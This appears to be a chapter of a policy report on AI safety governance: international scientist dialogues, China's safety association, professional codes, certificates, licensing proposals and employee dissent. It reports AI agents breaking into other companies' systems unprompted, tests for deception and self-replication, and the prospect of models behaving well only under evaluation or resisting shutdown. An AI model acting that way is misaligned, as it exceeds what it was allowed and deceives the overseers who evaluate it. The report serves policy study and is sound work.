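Two other projects produced agreement by asking less of governments. Singapore hosted a conference in April 2025 to identify safety research that people in different countries considered valuable. The conference led to the Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which 88 people from 11 countries signed. An expanded edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), appeared in July. It covers how to assess the risk of losing control of a system, build reliable systems, and test dangerous abilities on secure infrastructure. Researchers from Tsinghua and Google DeepMind have contributed to the project.

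The International AI Safety Report is closer to the UN's climate science panel. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned it, with Bengio as chair. For the second edition, published in February 2026, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel, and more than 100 experts contributed (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The experts had full control of the text. Yao, Zhang and Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, are among the contributors.

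The report reviews evidence and does not recommend policies. This makes it easier for rival governments to support, because a minister can accept a finding about cyberattacks without accepting limits on domestic companies. The report also leaves out the policy aims that Haas thought an epistemic community needed to move governments in the same direction.

### The letter of October 2026

The scientists' open letter on containment was more specific, and its signatories could point to several recent incidents. Over the summer, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face without any human telling them to, and Anthropic, Meta and Google reported that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. According to The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026), the scientists expected later incidents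 to be "far more damaging to our exposed critical infrastructure".

The scientists' demand that developers initially keep such models off the internet is close to a standard in the strict sense, because an inspector could check whether a test computer was connected. They also argued that voluntary company commitments were not enough and that the proposed registry of serious incidents should eventually become public, Reuters reported.

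Several signatories advise governments. Hadfield had recently joined the Canadian prime minister's AI advisory council, and Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis jointly lead the research programme of Canada's AI Safety Institute. Canada is therefore a good place to look for early effects, although most of the models that caused the incidents came from American companies.

### What China took up

The fullest study of how safety ideas entered Chinese policy is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents. It covers the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing institutions including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research bodies under the industry ministry. Despite its name, CnAISDA is not a professional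 association that practitioners join. Its founders present it as China's counterpart to the safety institutes that Britain and the United States created in 2023.

Some of the concern already existed in China. In 2021 an advisory body to the science ministry, chaired by Xue, published ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control. The ministries that wrote binding rules were more worried about politically sensitive content. In 2023 Chinese scientists signed an international statement on the risk of extinction from AI and attended the first IDAIS meeting and the Bletchley summit. After the British and American institutes opened, a few of them wanted a Chinese equivalent.

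The idea behind CnAISDA came up at a Beijing conference in June 2024, when Chinese panellists responded warmly to a suggestion by the American physicist Max Tegmark. In July the Communist Party's leadership set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety, but did not say which risks it meant. Several institutions then competed for the role, and CnAISDA's founders launched it as a coalition at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

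The clearest trace of the dialogues is in the launch document, which includes calls for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines" and for early warning thresholds for systems that could threaten human existence. Participants in the Beijing and Venice dialogues had discussed both. Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng, whom Singer and colleagues identify as central to building the association, all signed the Beijing and Venice statements. The overlap of people and language makes influence likely, though the founders could also have taken these terms from British policy.

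CnAISDA has done less than its counterparts. In mid-2025 it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had more than 100 employees and £50 million a year. Its website was only in English, and it did not test models, though several of its member institutions did. Singer and colleagues concluded that the government probably supported it mainly to take part in international discussions. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, an official from China's economic planning agency publicly confirmed that the association had government support.

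Chinese companies also adopted a domestic version of safety commitments made abroad. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers including China's Zhipu AI promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds that would trigger protective measures. Zhipu's chief executive had signed the IDAIS red lines two months earlier. In December, a Chinese industry alliance guided by the industry ministry released its own commitments, and 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed them.

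By July 2025 the number of signatories had reached 22. The companies' alliance had also revised the text to cover "frontier" risks, without defining them, and had removed its references to AI agents. Concordia AI described the published accounts of what companies were doing as "relatively generic". Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts whether any company has delayed or changed a model, so the commitments are evidence that companies have adopted safety norms, but not yet that they follow them.

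The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had helped host the Shanghai dialogue, worked with Concordia AI on a risk framework that sets red lines and earlier warning levels. The laboratory's researchers then tested 18 leading models against these thresholds for abilities such as hacking, deception and self-replication. The framework is voluntary, but other laboratories can repeat the tests.

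Attention also rose among the Communist Party's leaders. The Politburo held a study session on AI in April 2025, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo, told the Shanghai conference that AI able to train itself might escape human control. Zheng had not spoken publicly on the subject before, so concern may have spread beyond the scientists who attended the dialogues.

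### What Chinese readers see of Western arguments

Safety ideas also reach China through the technology press. For *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, collected 61 Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays. The essays included *AI 2027*, a scenario about a race to superhuman AI, and one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. About 85 percent of the Chinese pieces were neutral in tone. Coverage of *AI 2027* and coverage of Amodei's essay each probably reached more than a million readers.

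Chinese editors and writers often left out the geopolitics. Only 43 percent of the sources mentioned U.S.-China competition, although it was central to all four essays. A financial news service published an almost complete translation of Amodei's essay that omitted the paragraph naming the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. The study attributes such omissions mainly to self-censorship and to readers' greater interest in technology.

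This filtering probably helps warnings about losing control of AI circulate, but it also removes much of the discussion of rivalry, the main obstacle to any joint limit. A neutral summary doesn't show that readers were persuaded, and the study does not trace any regulation to the articles. Guest, who supervised the study, was also one of the researchers behind the CnAISDA study, so the two accounts of ideas spreading into China are not fully independent.

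### What reached Washington

The dialogues have had less visible effect on American policy. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. That June his administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though it kept many of the institute's functions. Yaqi Li argued in the contest runner-up essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) that the American experts who meet their Chinese counterparts tend to work in different circles from the security specialists who brief Congress.

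Li's best example is a glossary from an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security, which the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua have run since October 2019. The dialogue is privately funded and has met twelve times. In August 2024 the participants published parallel American and Chinese definitions of AI terms, which they updated in January 2026. Li considers the definitions more precise than anything the US government has produced, but found no mechanism for passing them to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes American technical standards.

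The route can work when governments want it, as it did in Britain. Jade Leung moved from the Centre for the Governance of AI to OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Safety Institute, taking ideas and contacts with her. Joining the government is the step in Haas's mechanism that makes expert influence last, and Li recommends that the American and Chinese governments recruit in the same way.

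The proposed US–China incident channel comes closest to what the scientists had wanted. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to keep talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The Venice signatories had called for emergency agreements two years earlier. In July 2025, Concordia AI, Tsinghua, the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford researchers held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination.

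The resemblance does not establish a link. Washington and Moscow had used hotlines since 1963, and the summer's hacking incidents gave Washington and Beijing a reason to want one for AI. Former American officials told the South China Morning Post that the talks would also give Washington useful information about China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). If gathering such information is the main motive, officials will want experts who can learn what the other side is doing, and may care less about what the experts jointly recommend.

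### Research cooperation without policy coordination

Li distinguishes research cooperation from policy coordination. Researchers in the two countries have kept producing joint statements, definitions and risk assessments, even as their governments moved apart. On 10 March 2026, for example, staff of the Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare the two countries' rules for frontier AI and discuss international coordination. Li has held research posts at Fudan and may be inclined to value such meetings, but the regular contact is easy to confirm.

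The AI dialogues survived partly because foundations pay for most of them, so no government can end them by cutting a budget. Climate talks between the United States and China had depended on presidents and their envoys, and shrank when Trump first took office. The AI dialogues have also required little of either government. Neither had to restrict a company because scientists agreed on a definition, and meetings that threatened commercial or military plans might have been harder to continue.

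Policy coordination has barely begun. Li's essay predates the September talks, but they changed little. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the presidents' summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. Governments also have different priorities from the experts. Before this summer's UN dialogue on AI, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments were the only group to put building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

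Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues hopefully that talks between scientists can make AI safety somewhat less political. The talks have probably helped on subjects where both governments already feel vulnerable. Cyberattacks and biological misuse were the topics of the London meeting, and a long-standing participant in the unofficial US–China talks also described them as shared concerns in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026).

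Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua, is more cautious in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Dong thinks scientists can decide which abilities to test, what evidence developers should provide, and how to run independent checks without exposing trade secrets or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). But Dong considers it naive to expect verification to remove politics completely, since people will still dispute where the red lines belong and where the test data came from. Similarly, the experts at Geneva in 1958 agreed on how to detect a nuclear explosion, but their governments then spent years arguing about inspections. Seismologists at least had a signal that any country could record from a distance, whereas a developer can train a dangerous model without leaving outsiders much to measure.

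## What AI practitioners have now: associations, codes, conference rules and certificates

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together a few dozen senior scientists at a time, and most AI practitioners will never attend one. Professional norms would have to reach other practitioners through the societies they join, the conferences where they publish and the certificates their employers ask for. All of these exist in AI, but a researcher at a leading developer could ignore most of them and lose very little.

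### Seven bodies compared

Two general societies have far more members than any body devoted to AI. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) covers computing, and IEEE covers electrical engineering and related fields, including computing. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a US-based society for AI researchers, and the NeurIPS Foundation, a non-profit, runs the NeurIPS conference. The main Chinese societies are the China Computer Federation (CCF) and the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI). Both belong to CAST, the state-backed federation that represents China in the Washington Accord. The newest body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), was founded in 2024.

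| Body | Who belongs | Code | Power to discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 103,009 members, more than half outside the US | Code of ethics, first adopted in 1972 and last revised in 2018 | Expulsion, and bans from its conferences and publications |
| IEEE | Nearly 500,000 members in about 190 countries | Code of ethics for all members | Censure, suspension or expulsion |
| AAAI | Thousands of AI researchers in many countries | Code adapted from ACM's | Bans from its conferences and publications |
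| NeurIPS Foundation | No members; 25,677 authors had papers at its 2025 conference | Code of ethics for papers and code of conduct for events | Rejecting papers and excluding people from the conference |
| CCF | Around 100,000 members, nearly all in China | Its charter and CAST's general rules for scientists | Removing members |
| CAAI | Researchers and institutions in China | Its charter and CAST's general rules; it also has an AI ethics committee | Removing members |
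| IASEAI | More than 2,000 members, plus affiliated organisations | Policy statements, but apparently no code of practice | Little beyond ending a membership |

The ACM figure is for its 2025 financial year (Crick, 2026, *New role*). ACM and IEEE have members in rival countries, but nobody needs to belong to either to work in AI. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) pointed out that the worst penalty either can impose is expulsion, and that an expelled member can keep working.

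The CCF has more influence through its ratings than through its power to remove members. It grades international conferences and journals A, B or C, and many Chinese universities consult the list when they hire, promote or award doctorates. NeurIPS has long had an A. The CCF could redirect the work of thousands of researchers by changing a grade.

IASEAI grew out of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. A steering committee under Stuart Russell began work in May 2024, and the association became a non-profit that November, according to CDAC Network, a humanitarian group that has joined as an affiliate. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended its 2026 conference in Paris (Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*). Its council includes people from IBM and the AI company Hugging Face, as well as CDAC's director, who works in humanitarian aid. IASEAI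 supports technical research and wants enforceable rules that go further than industry self-regulation. It resembles a coalition of researchers and campaigners more than a medical association, and it controls nothing that a practitioner needs. Even if every member had published at NeurIPS in 2025, they would have made up about 8 percent of that year's authors.

AAAI and ACM also hold an annual conference on AI, ethics and society, most recently in Malmö in October 2026, according to AAAI (2026). Researchers can debate norms there, but the debates do not produce binding rules.

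### Where the leading researchers work

An association that hopes to carry norms between the United States and China needs members in both. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026), estimates where leading researchers work. It traces the careers of more than 10,000 people, about 40 percent of those who wrote the 5,823 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Of the researchers traced, 41 percent worked in China and 34 percent in the United States. In 2022 the United States led China by 46 percent to 27 percent.

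The share of researchers with a first degree from China who work there also rose, from 57 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025. Peking University replaced Google at the top of the ranking of institutions. But the United States still attracts about 30 Chinese researchers for every one it loses to China.

The data have weaknesses. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that researchers report their own careers on OpenReview, the website where they submit NeurIPS papers. The 2022 sample was also much smaller. Finally, the count covers only people who publish. Leading American companies keep much of their best work private, so the count probably understates the American share of people building frontier models.

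Even so, American professional bodies could not set norms for the whole field alone. NeurIPS is better placed than most because researchers in both countries want to publish there, but a 2026 dispute over sanctions has raised doubts about whether that will last.

### How ACM enforces its code

ACM has the most detailed disciplinary procedure of the general computing bodies. Under the 2022 version of its rules, anyone can complain that a member has broken the code, normally within 180 days. The chair of the Committee on Professional Ethics decides whether to pursue the complaint. Staff or committee members may then interview witnesses and read documents, and the chair can recommend anything from a letter of admonishment to a publication ban or expulsion.

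A member who contests the outcome can have a hearing before ACM's council or, if ACM offers it, a panel of three council members. The council must decide whether a violation more likely than not occurred, and a penalty requires the votes of three-fourths of all its members. The 2022 rules sent appeals to ACM's president, but ACM now has a separate appeals committee, which expects appeals to include new material or other substantive information.

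This procedure would be hard to use against a reckless AI developer. ACM may decline any complaint, particularly if another organisation has a greater interest in the matter or someone has already taken it to court. Most serious incidents at an AI company would meet one of those conditions. Proceedings are confidential, although ACM may announce the result to its members. An article in Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, mentions the argument that ACM's central place in computing obliges it to disclose more about violations.

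ACM sometimes imposes its heaviest penalties. Don Gotterbarn, who helped lead the revision of the code, described a case in which repeated violations led to loss of membership and a ban, according to a summary on his author page. A ban from ACM's publications would hurt many academics, but NeurIPS and several other leading AI conferences publish their papers elsewhere.

### Does the code change decisions?

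ACM says its code should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. Researchers at North Carolina State University tested whether it does by giving the same set of dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*). The professionals worked in the United States and had at least five years' experience.

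Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on ACM's code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then responded to 11 vignettes in random order, choosing one of two actions or "unsure". In one vignette, a developer could copy company data to a personal drive to finish the work at home, or stay late at the office. The researchers adapted most of the vignettes from questions that developers had posted online, and the rest from an earlier study of business students.

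The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any vignette, among either students or professionals. The result was the same when they excluded students who had barely looked at the material.

One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software detected official tests and lowered a car's pollution during them. Judging from the response counts, 42 of the 105 professionals were willing to write test-evading software: 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics and 21 of the 56 who had not. This vignette is the most relevant to AI safety, since a developer could also tune a model to behave well only under evaluation.

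Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen case afterwards, and none of them had agreed to write the software. The difference from other students was statistically significant, though students who follow the news may also differ in other ways. The researchers suggested that teaching developers about notorious cases might do more than giving them a code of ethics.

The study could have missed a small effect. On a vignette about the duty to report a problem, 71 percent of professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 59 percent of those who did not. With only about 50 people in each group, the researchers could not distinguish a gap of that size from chance. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment compared ACM's code with a general appeal to good conduct. Participants reported only what they would do, without pressure from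 a manager or a deadline.

Only 39 of the 105 professionals knew that the ACM had a code, so most developers are never in the situation the researchers created, in which someone hands them the code and tells them to use it.

Later studies have not overturned this result or tested it much further. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several other studies that found guidelines alone do not change professionals' decisions. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) reviews evidence that codes such as ACM's often give too little practical guidance to affect daily work. No larger experiment with AI practitioners seems to exist.

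Findings on codes in other occupations are mixed. McNamara and colleagues list six studies in which people with a code made fewer unethical choices and two that found no effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis that may explain the difference: a code had no discernible effect by itself, but codes did matter where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. Christensen and colleagues found much the same about accounting standards, which did little for investors until regulators began checking the accounts.

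### Ethics rules at NeurIPS

Conferences can refuse a paper, as medical journals did in 2005. In 2020, NeurIPS became the first major AI conference to require every author to discuss the broader impact of their work, including its possible harms, but the organisers said they would not reject a paper solely because of this statement.

Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos read 300 of the statements and found that they varied greatly in how specific they were and whether they dealt with harms. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues compiled the statements from all of that year's accepted papers, nearly 1,900. Many statements were brief, and some authors declared that the requirement did not apply to them. Ashurst and colleagues concluded that authors needed better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion of what makes a good statement.

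Reviewers could also flag papers for a separate ethics review. In 2020 the conference received more than 9,000 submissions and rejected four on ethical grounds. It accepted another seven on condition that the authors dealt with the reviewers' concerns.

These studies cannot show whether the statements changed anyone's research, because researchers wrote them after finishing the work. Medical editors avoided this problem by requiring researchers to register a trial before enrolling the first patient. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI has tried something similar, holding back grants until applicants had told an ethics panel what risks their project posed and how they would reduce them. Michael Bernstein and colleagues reported in 2021 that 58 percent of the researchers who went through the process felt it had influenced the design of their project. The timing gave researchers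 a chance to change their plans, though the university evaluated its own scheme.

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. Authors answer questions, with explanations, on topics such as data, computing resources, treatment of human participants and possible harms to society. The conference now rejects submissions without a checklist, but an author can answer "no" and still get a paper accepted.

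The strongest evidence that conference rules work comes from code sharing, which is easier to regulate than safety. In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist and asked authors to release their code. Joelle Pineau and colleagues, who ran the programme, reported that the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half in 2018 to about three-quarters in 2019. Sharing code was already becoming more common, so the rule did not cause the whole increase. The rule suited code sharing because reviewers could see whether a paper came with code, and because authors benefit when other researchers build on their work, which is more likely if the code is available.

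At the 2024 conference, organisers let authors use a language model to review their checklist answers before submitting. More than 70 percent of survey respondents found it useful, and a similar share planned to revise their paper or checklist. The organisers also found that authors could fool the system with invented justifications.

In January 2026, GPTZero reported at least 100 invented references in about 50 NeurIPS 2025 papers, around 1 percent of those it examined. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-written text, so it had a product to promote. But a reviewer can check a reference in a minute, and reviewers are unlikely to do better with claims about social harm, which can take years to test.

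### What the certificates test

The best-known personal certificate in AI governance is the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional credential, which the IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, introduced in 2024. Candidates take a 100-question multiple-choice exam that lasts about three hours. It covers the basics of AI governance, the laws and standards that apply to AI, and how an organisation should manage AI systems that it builds or uses. Holders must continue training to renew the certificate.

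The exam tests whether a compliance officer knows what a risk assessment should contain. Candidates never have to examine a model or show that they can find a dangerous ability in one. This is reasonable for the lawyers and privacy managers who take the exam, but the certificate is weak evidence that someone has the skills needed at a frontier laboratory.

IEEE's CertifAIEd programme certifies both people and products. People train to judge AI systems on accountability, privacy, transparency and bias, while organisations can submit a system for assessment and use IEEE's mark if it passes. This mark is the AI certificate most like ASME's stamp, but the scheme is voluntary, and its criteria suit a system that screens job applicants better than a model that might break into other computers.

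Two other schemes more closely resemble accounting. In 2025 ISACA, an association for information-systems auditors, introduced an AI audit credential for people who already hold certain audit qualifications. They answer to their original professional bodies as well as to ISACA. Companies can also be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI. An outside auditor checks whether the company has policies, assigns responsibilities and reviews its risks, and several leading developers have passed. A company could pass and still release a dangerous model, since the standard covers how companies manage risk and does not set safety limits for models.

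No country requires practitioners to hold any of these personal certificates, and an AI researcher who lost one could keep working. No study seems to have compared the conduct of people with and without them. The certificates could matter more if governments or customers asked for them. The September 2026 accord at the White House might encourage this, although it does not specify what qualifications a company's external auditors need.

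### The proposal to license AI engineers

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University in New York, proposed in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Washington University Law Review, 2025) that engineers should need a licence to build commercial AI products. The profession would write technical standards for different uses of AI and discipline its own members. Sharma wants to influence design decisions while engineers are making them, because courts and regulators usually act after a product has caused harm.

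In Gosier's (2026) interview *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic 'Oath' for Developers*, Sharma argued that a profession gives its members a loyalty to something other than their employer. An engineer could cite professional standards to refuse an order without having to resign, and an association could investigate misconduct and protect members who objected. When she wrote her article, she thought rogue AI was a long-term problem and did not expect to see it within a year.

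A licence that could be revoked would give the profession the penalty its codes lack. A doctor who refuses an improper order can tell the hospital that obeying would put their licence at risk, and that any replacement would face the same risk. An AI engineer who refuses today can't make this argument, and a manager can give the task to a colleague.

Few software engineers have sought licences when they were available. Texas began to license software engineers in 1998. ACM opposed licensing the next year, arguing that it was premature and would not make software more reliable. The organisation that writes American engineering exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 but ended it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it in five sittings. Most states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products, so candidates had little to gain. A licence for AI engineers would need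 a law that removed this exemption.

The law would also have to define "AI engineer". A frontier model depends on people who collect data, write training software, design tests and manage computing clusters, and many of them studied physics or mathematics. A rule that licensed only the person who approves a release, as with an engineer who signs off on a bridge, would be easier to apply but would protect fewer dissenters.

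Self-regulation also has risks. The Justice Department accused ASME's committee of keeping out foreign competitors, and the American Psychological Association loosened its ethics rules to please the Pentagon. Well-known companies could dominate an AI licensing board and set requirements that small rivals or developers of open models could not meet.

Sharma doubts that the United States will slow down AI development unless its competitors do. Licensing has the same problem, since an American licence would not bind researchers in China, where Carnegie found the largest share of leading authors. Countries could recognise each other's licences, as they recognise engineering degrees under the Washington Accord, but they would first have to create the licences. Sharma called her proposal "not a quick fix" and said the people who build AI should first have more chances to meet and share knowledge.

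### Four differences from medicine

In 2019, Mittelstadt identified four reasons why medicine's approach to ethics might not work for AI. He was responding to at least 84 sets of AI principles, many of which resembled the principles of medical ethics. AI has changed a great deal since then, and some of his reasons have held up better than others.

His first reason was that AI developers lack a common aim. Doctors disagree about treatment, but they share a legally recognised duty to the patient. Developers have no equivalent of the patient, and their employers' interests may conflict with those of the people a system affects. This is still largely true. OpenAI and Anthropic are now public benefit corporations, whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit, but that duty gives an individual engineer no right to refuse work. The argument is weaker for catastrophic risks than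 for harms such as unfair credit scoring. A lender can profit from a system that treats its customers unfairly, but a global disaster caused by a model would also harm the engineers who built it and their families.

Mittelstadt also thought AI lacked a professional history from which clear norms of good conduct could develop. Medicine had scandals that forced it to spell out its obligations. After the public learned that American researchers in the Tuskegee study had left Black men with syphilis untreated, Congress passed a law on research ethics in 1974, and a national commission set out principles in the Belmont Report of 1978. The hacking incidents of 2026 might have a similar effect on AI. In the letter that followed, scientists asked for a specific practice, isolating new models from outside networks, whereas earlier principles had called for systems to be "fair" or to respect human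 dignity. But the medical scandal changed practice because Congress acted on it and tied research funding to the new rules.

His third reason was the absence of proven methods for turning principles into practice. Developers now have many more methods than in 2019, including published safety frameworks, tests for dangerous abilities and trials in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave. But a test can reveal a dangerous ability more easily than it can prove that none exists. Medicine can compare treated patients with untreated ones, but AI has no established way to show that a safety practice prevents rare disasters.

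The last difference was accountability. A negligent doctor can face a malpractice suit and lose the right to practise. AI practitioners still face nothing comparable as individuals, but the law has begun to hold their employers responsible. The EU's AI Act imposes duties, backed by fines, on companies that develop the most capable models. Mittelstadt made a similar recommendation, that AI ethics should focus more on organisations and their business models and less on individual failings.

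Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police, partly because he saw little sense in licensing professionals but not the people who build machines to replace them.

The comparison with medicine may also overstate how well medicine enforces its own rules, as the patchy enforcement of trial registration suggests. Doctors follow their rules most reliably where licensing boards, courts, funders or insurers can penalise them. AI practitioners could copy medicine's declarations quickly, but medicine took more than a century to build the institutions behind them.

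### How far researchers disagree about the risks

Mittelstadt warned that agreement on broad principles can hide deep disagreement. Surveys suggest this is true of AI researchers, who mostly support more work on safety but disagree about how much danger there is.

In late 2023, the largest survey of its kind, led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. About 68 percent thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Yet between 38 and 51 percent, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answer to most versions of the question was 5 percent. About 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but respondents disagreed on whether faster or slower progress would be better. Only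 about 15 percent of those invited took part, and people who worry about the subject may have been more likely to answer.

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a study published in 2025 and found two broad camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as a potentially uncontrollable agent. Seventy-eight percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down. Those least familiar with such arguments were also the least worried. Better training might therefore narrow the gap between the camps, although people who find the arguments implausible also have less reason to read about them.

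For a 2025 AAAI report on the future of AI research, 475 people, mostly academics, answered questions about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking). More than 70 percent disagreed that research towards it should halt until such systems could be fully controlled. A similar share preferred aiming for systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing general intelligence directly.

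All three surveys took place before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some opinions, and the AAAI responses reflect the technology of early 2025. A professional code that required members to pause their work would probably have divided the field at the time. A rule on testing models or reporting incidents would have a better chance of being accepted, because researchers can support it without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

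## Employers, competition law and unpublished work

AI researchers might accept a rule on testing models or reporting incidents, but most of those who build frontier models work for a handful of companies, which can dismiss them for refusing an assignment. Competition law also restricts what rival companies may agree among themselves, and outsiders see little of the companies' work.

### Why one engineer seldom refuses

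*The social dilemma in AI development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) describes engineers who find that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities and that fixing this would make it perform worse. They can tell their managers, who may ignore them or threaten to replace them. The example generalises from developers who approached the researchers at conferences, often to ask whether they should risk their jobs. The researchers call this a social dilemma because society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but each individual would lose too much by doing so.

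An example with invented numbers shows how this works. A company tells ten engineers to release a model whose safety tests they know to be flawed. It can replace up to five of them without delay, but if six or more refuse, it repeats the tests and dismisses nobody. Each engineer values the job at 10, loses 4 as a member of the public if the flawed release goes ahead, and loses 1 by joining a successful refusal, because refusing strains relations with management.

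| | 0–4 others refuse | Exactly 5 others refuse | 6–9 others refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer complies | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Engineer refuses | −4 | 9 | 9 |

An engineer who refuses alone loses the job, and the company releases the flawed model anyway. If all ten refuse, each ends up with 9, more than the 6 each gets if all comply. But an individual engineer does better by refusing only in the middle column, where one engineer's choice decides the outcome.

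Let p be the chance that exactly five others refuse, and suppose that otherwise fewer than five do. Refusing is then worth 9p − 4(1 − p), or 13p − 4, while complying is worth 6. The engineer should refuse only if p is above 10/13, or about 77 percent, and few people are that sure of their colleagues.

A professional body could change this calculation by penalising members who comply. If the expected penalty is 5, complying is worth only 1, and the engineer needs to be just 38 percent sure that the others will refuse. Colleagues face the same penalty, so each engineer has more reason to expect the others to refuse. If the expected penalty is above 10, refusing is better whatever the others do. Losing a licence could be a large enough penalty, because it closes off every job in the field, but only if the body is likely to find out.

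Strümke and colleagues propose roughly this remedy, with a mandatory licence for anyone who develops medium- or high-risk systems. They add that companies also face a dilemma, since one that behaves well may lose to rivals that don't. They think this dilemma would disappear if no company could find engineers willing to do unethical work. That depends on licensing covering nearly everyone a company could hire, including people abroad. Strümke and colleagues also worry that large technology companies might sponsor a professional body to shape its code.

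### What staff have done

Google employees showed in 2018 that joint pressure can work. Thousands signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025. A few months later, around 300 Google DeepMind staff in London were reportedly seeking to join a trade union, partly over the company's military work.

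In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their own leaders to refuse the same uses. They reasoned that the government could play the companies off against one another only while staff didn't know where the others stood. OpenAI soon reached an agreement with the Pentagon that it said contained similar limits, and its head of robotics resigned over the deal.

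*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July, drew in more companies. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed (Willison, 2026). They did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Most employees probably risked little by signing, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed.

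John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement partly because it helps establish "common knowledge" that the industry may need to coordinate. In the model above, such a statement raises each engineer's estimate of how many others would act, but this one did not commit anyone to refuse anything.

*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a blog post sceptical of Anthropic's motives, reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the company, resigned in September and said that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the risk above 10 percent within ten years. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that days later Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to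 slow down, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

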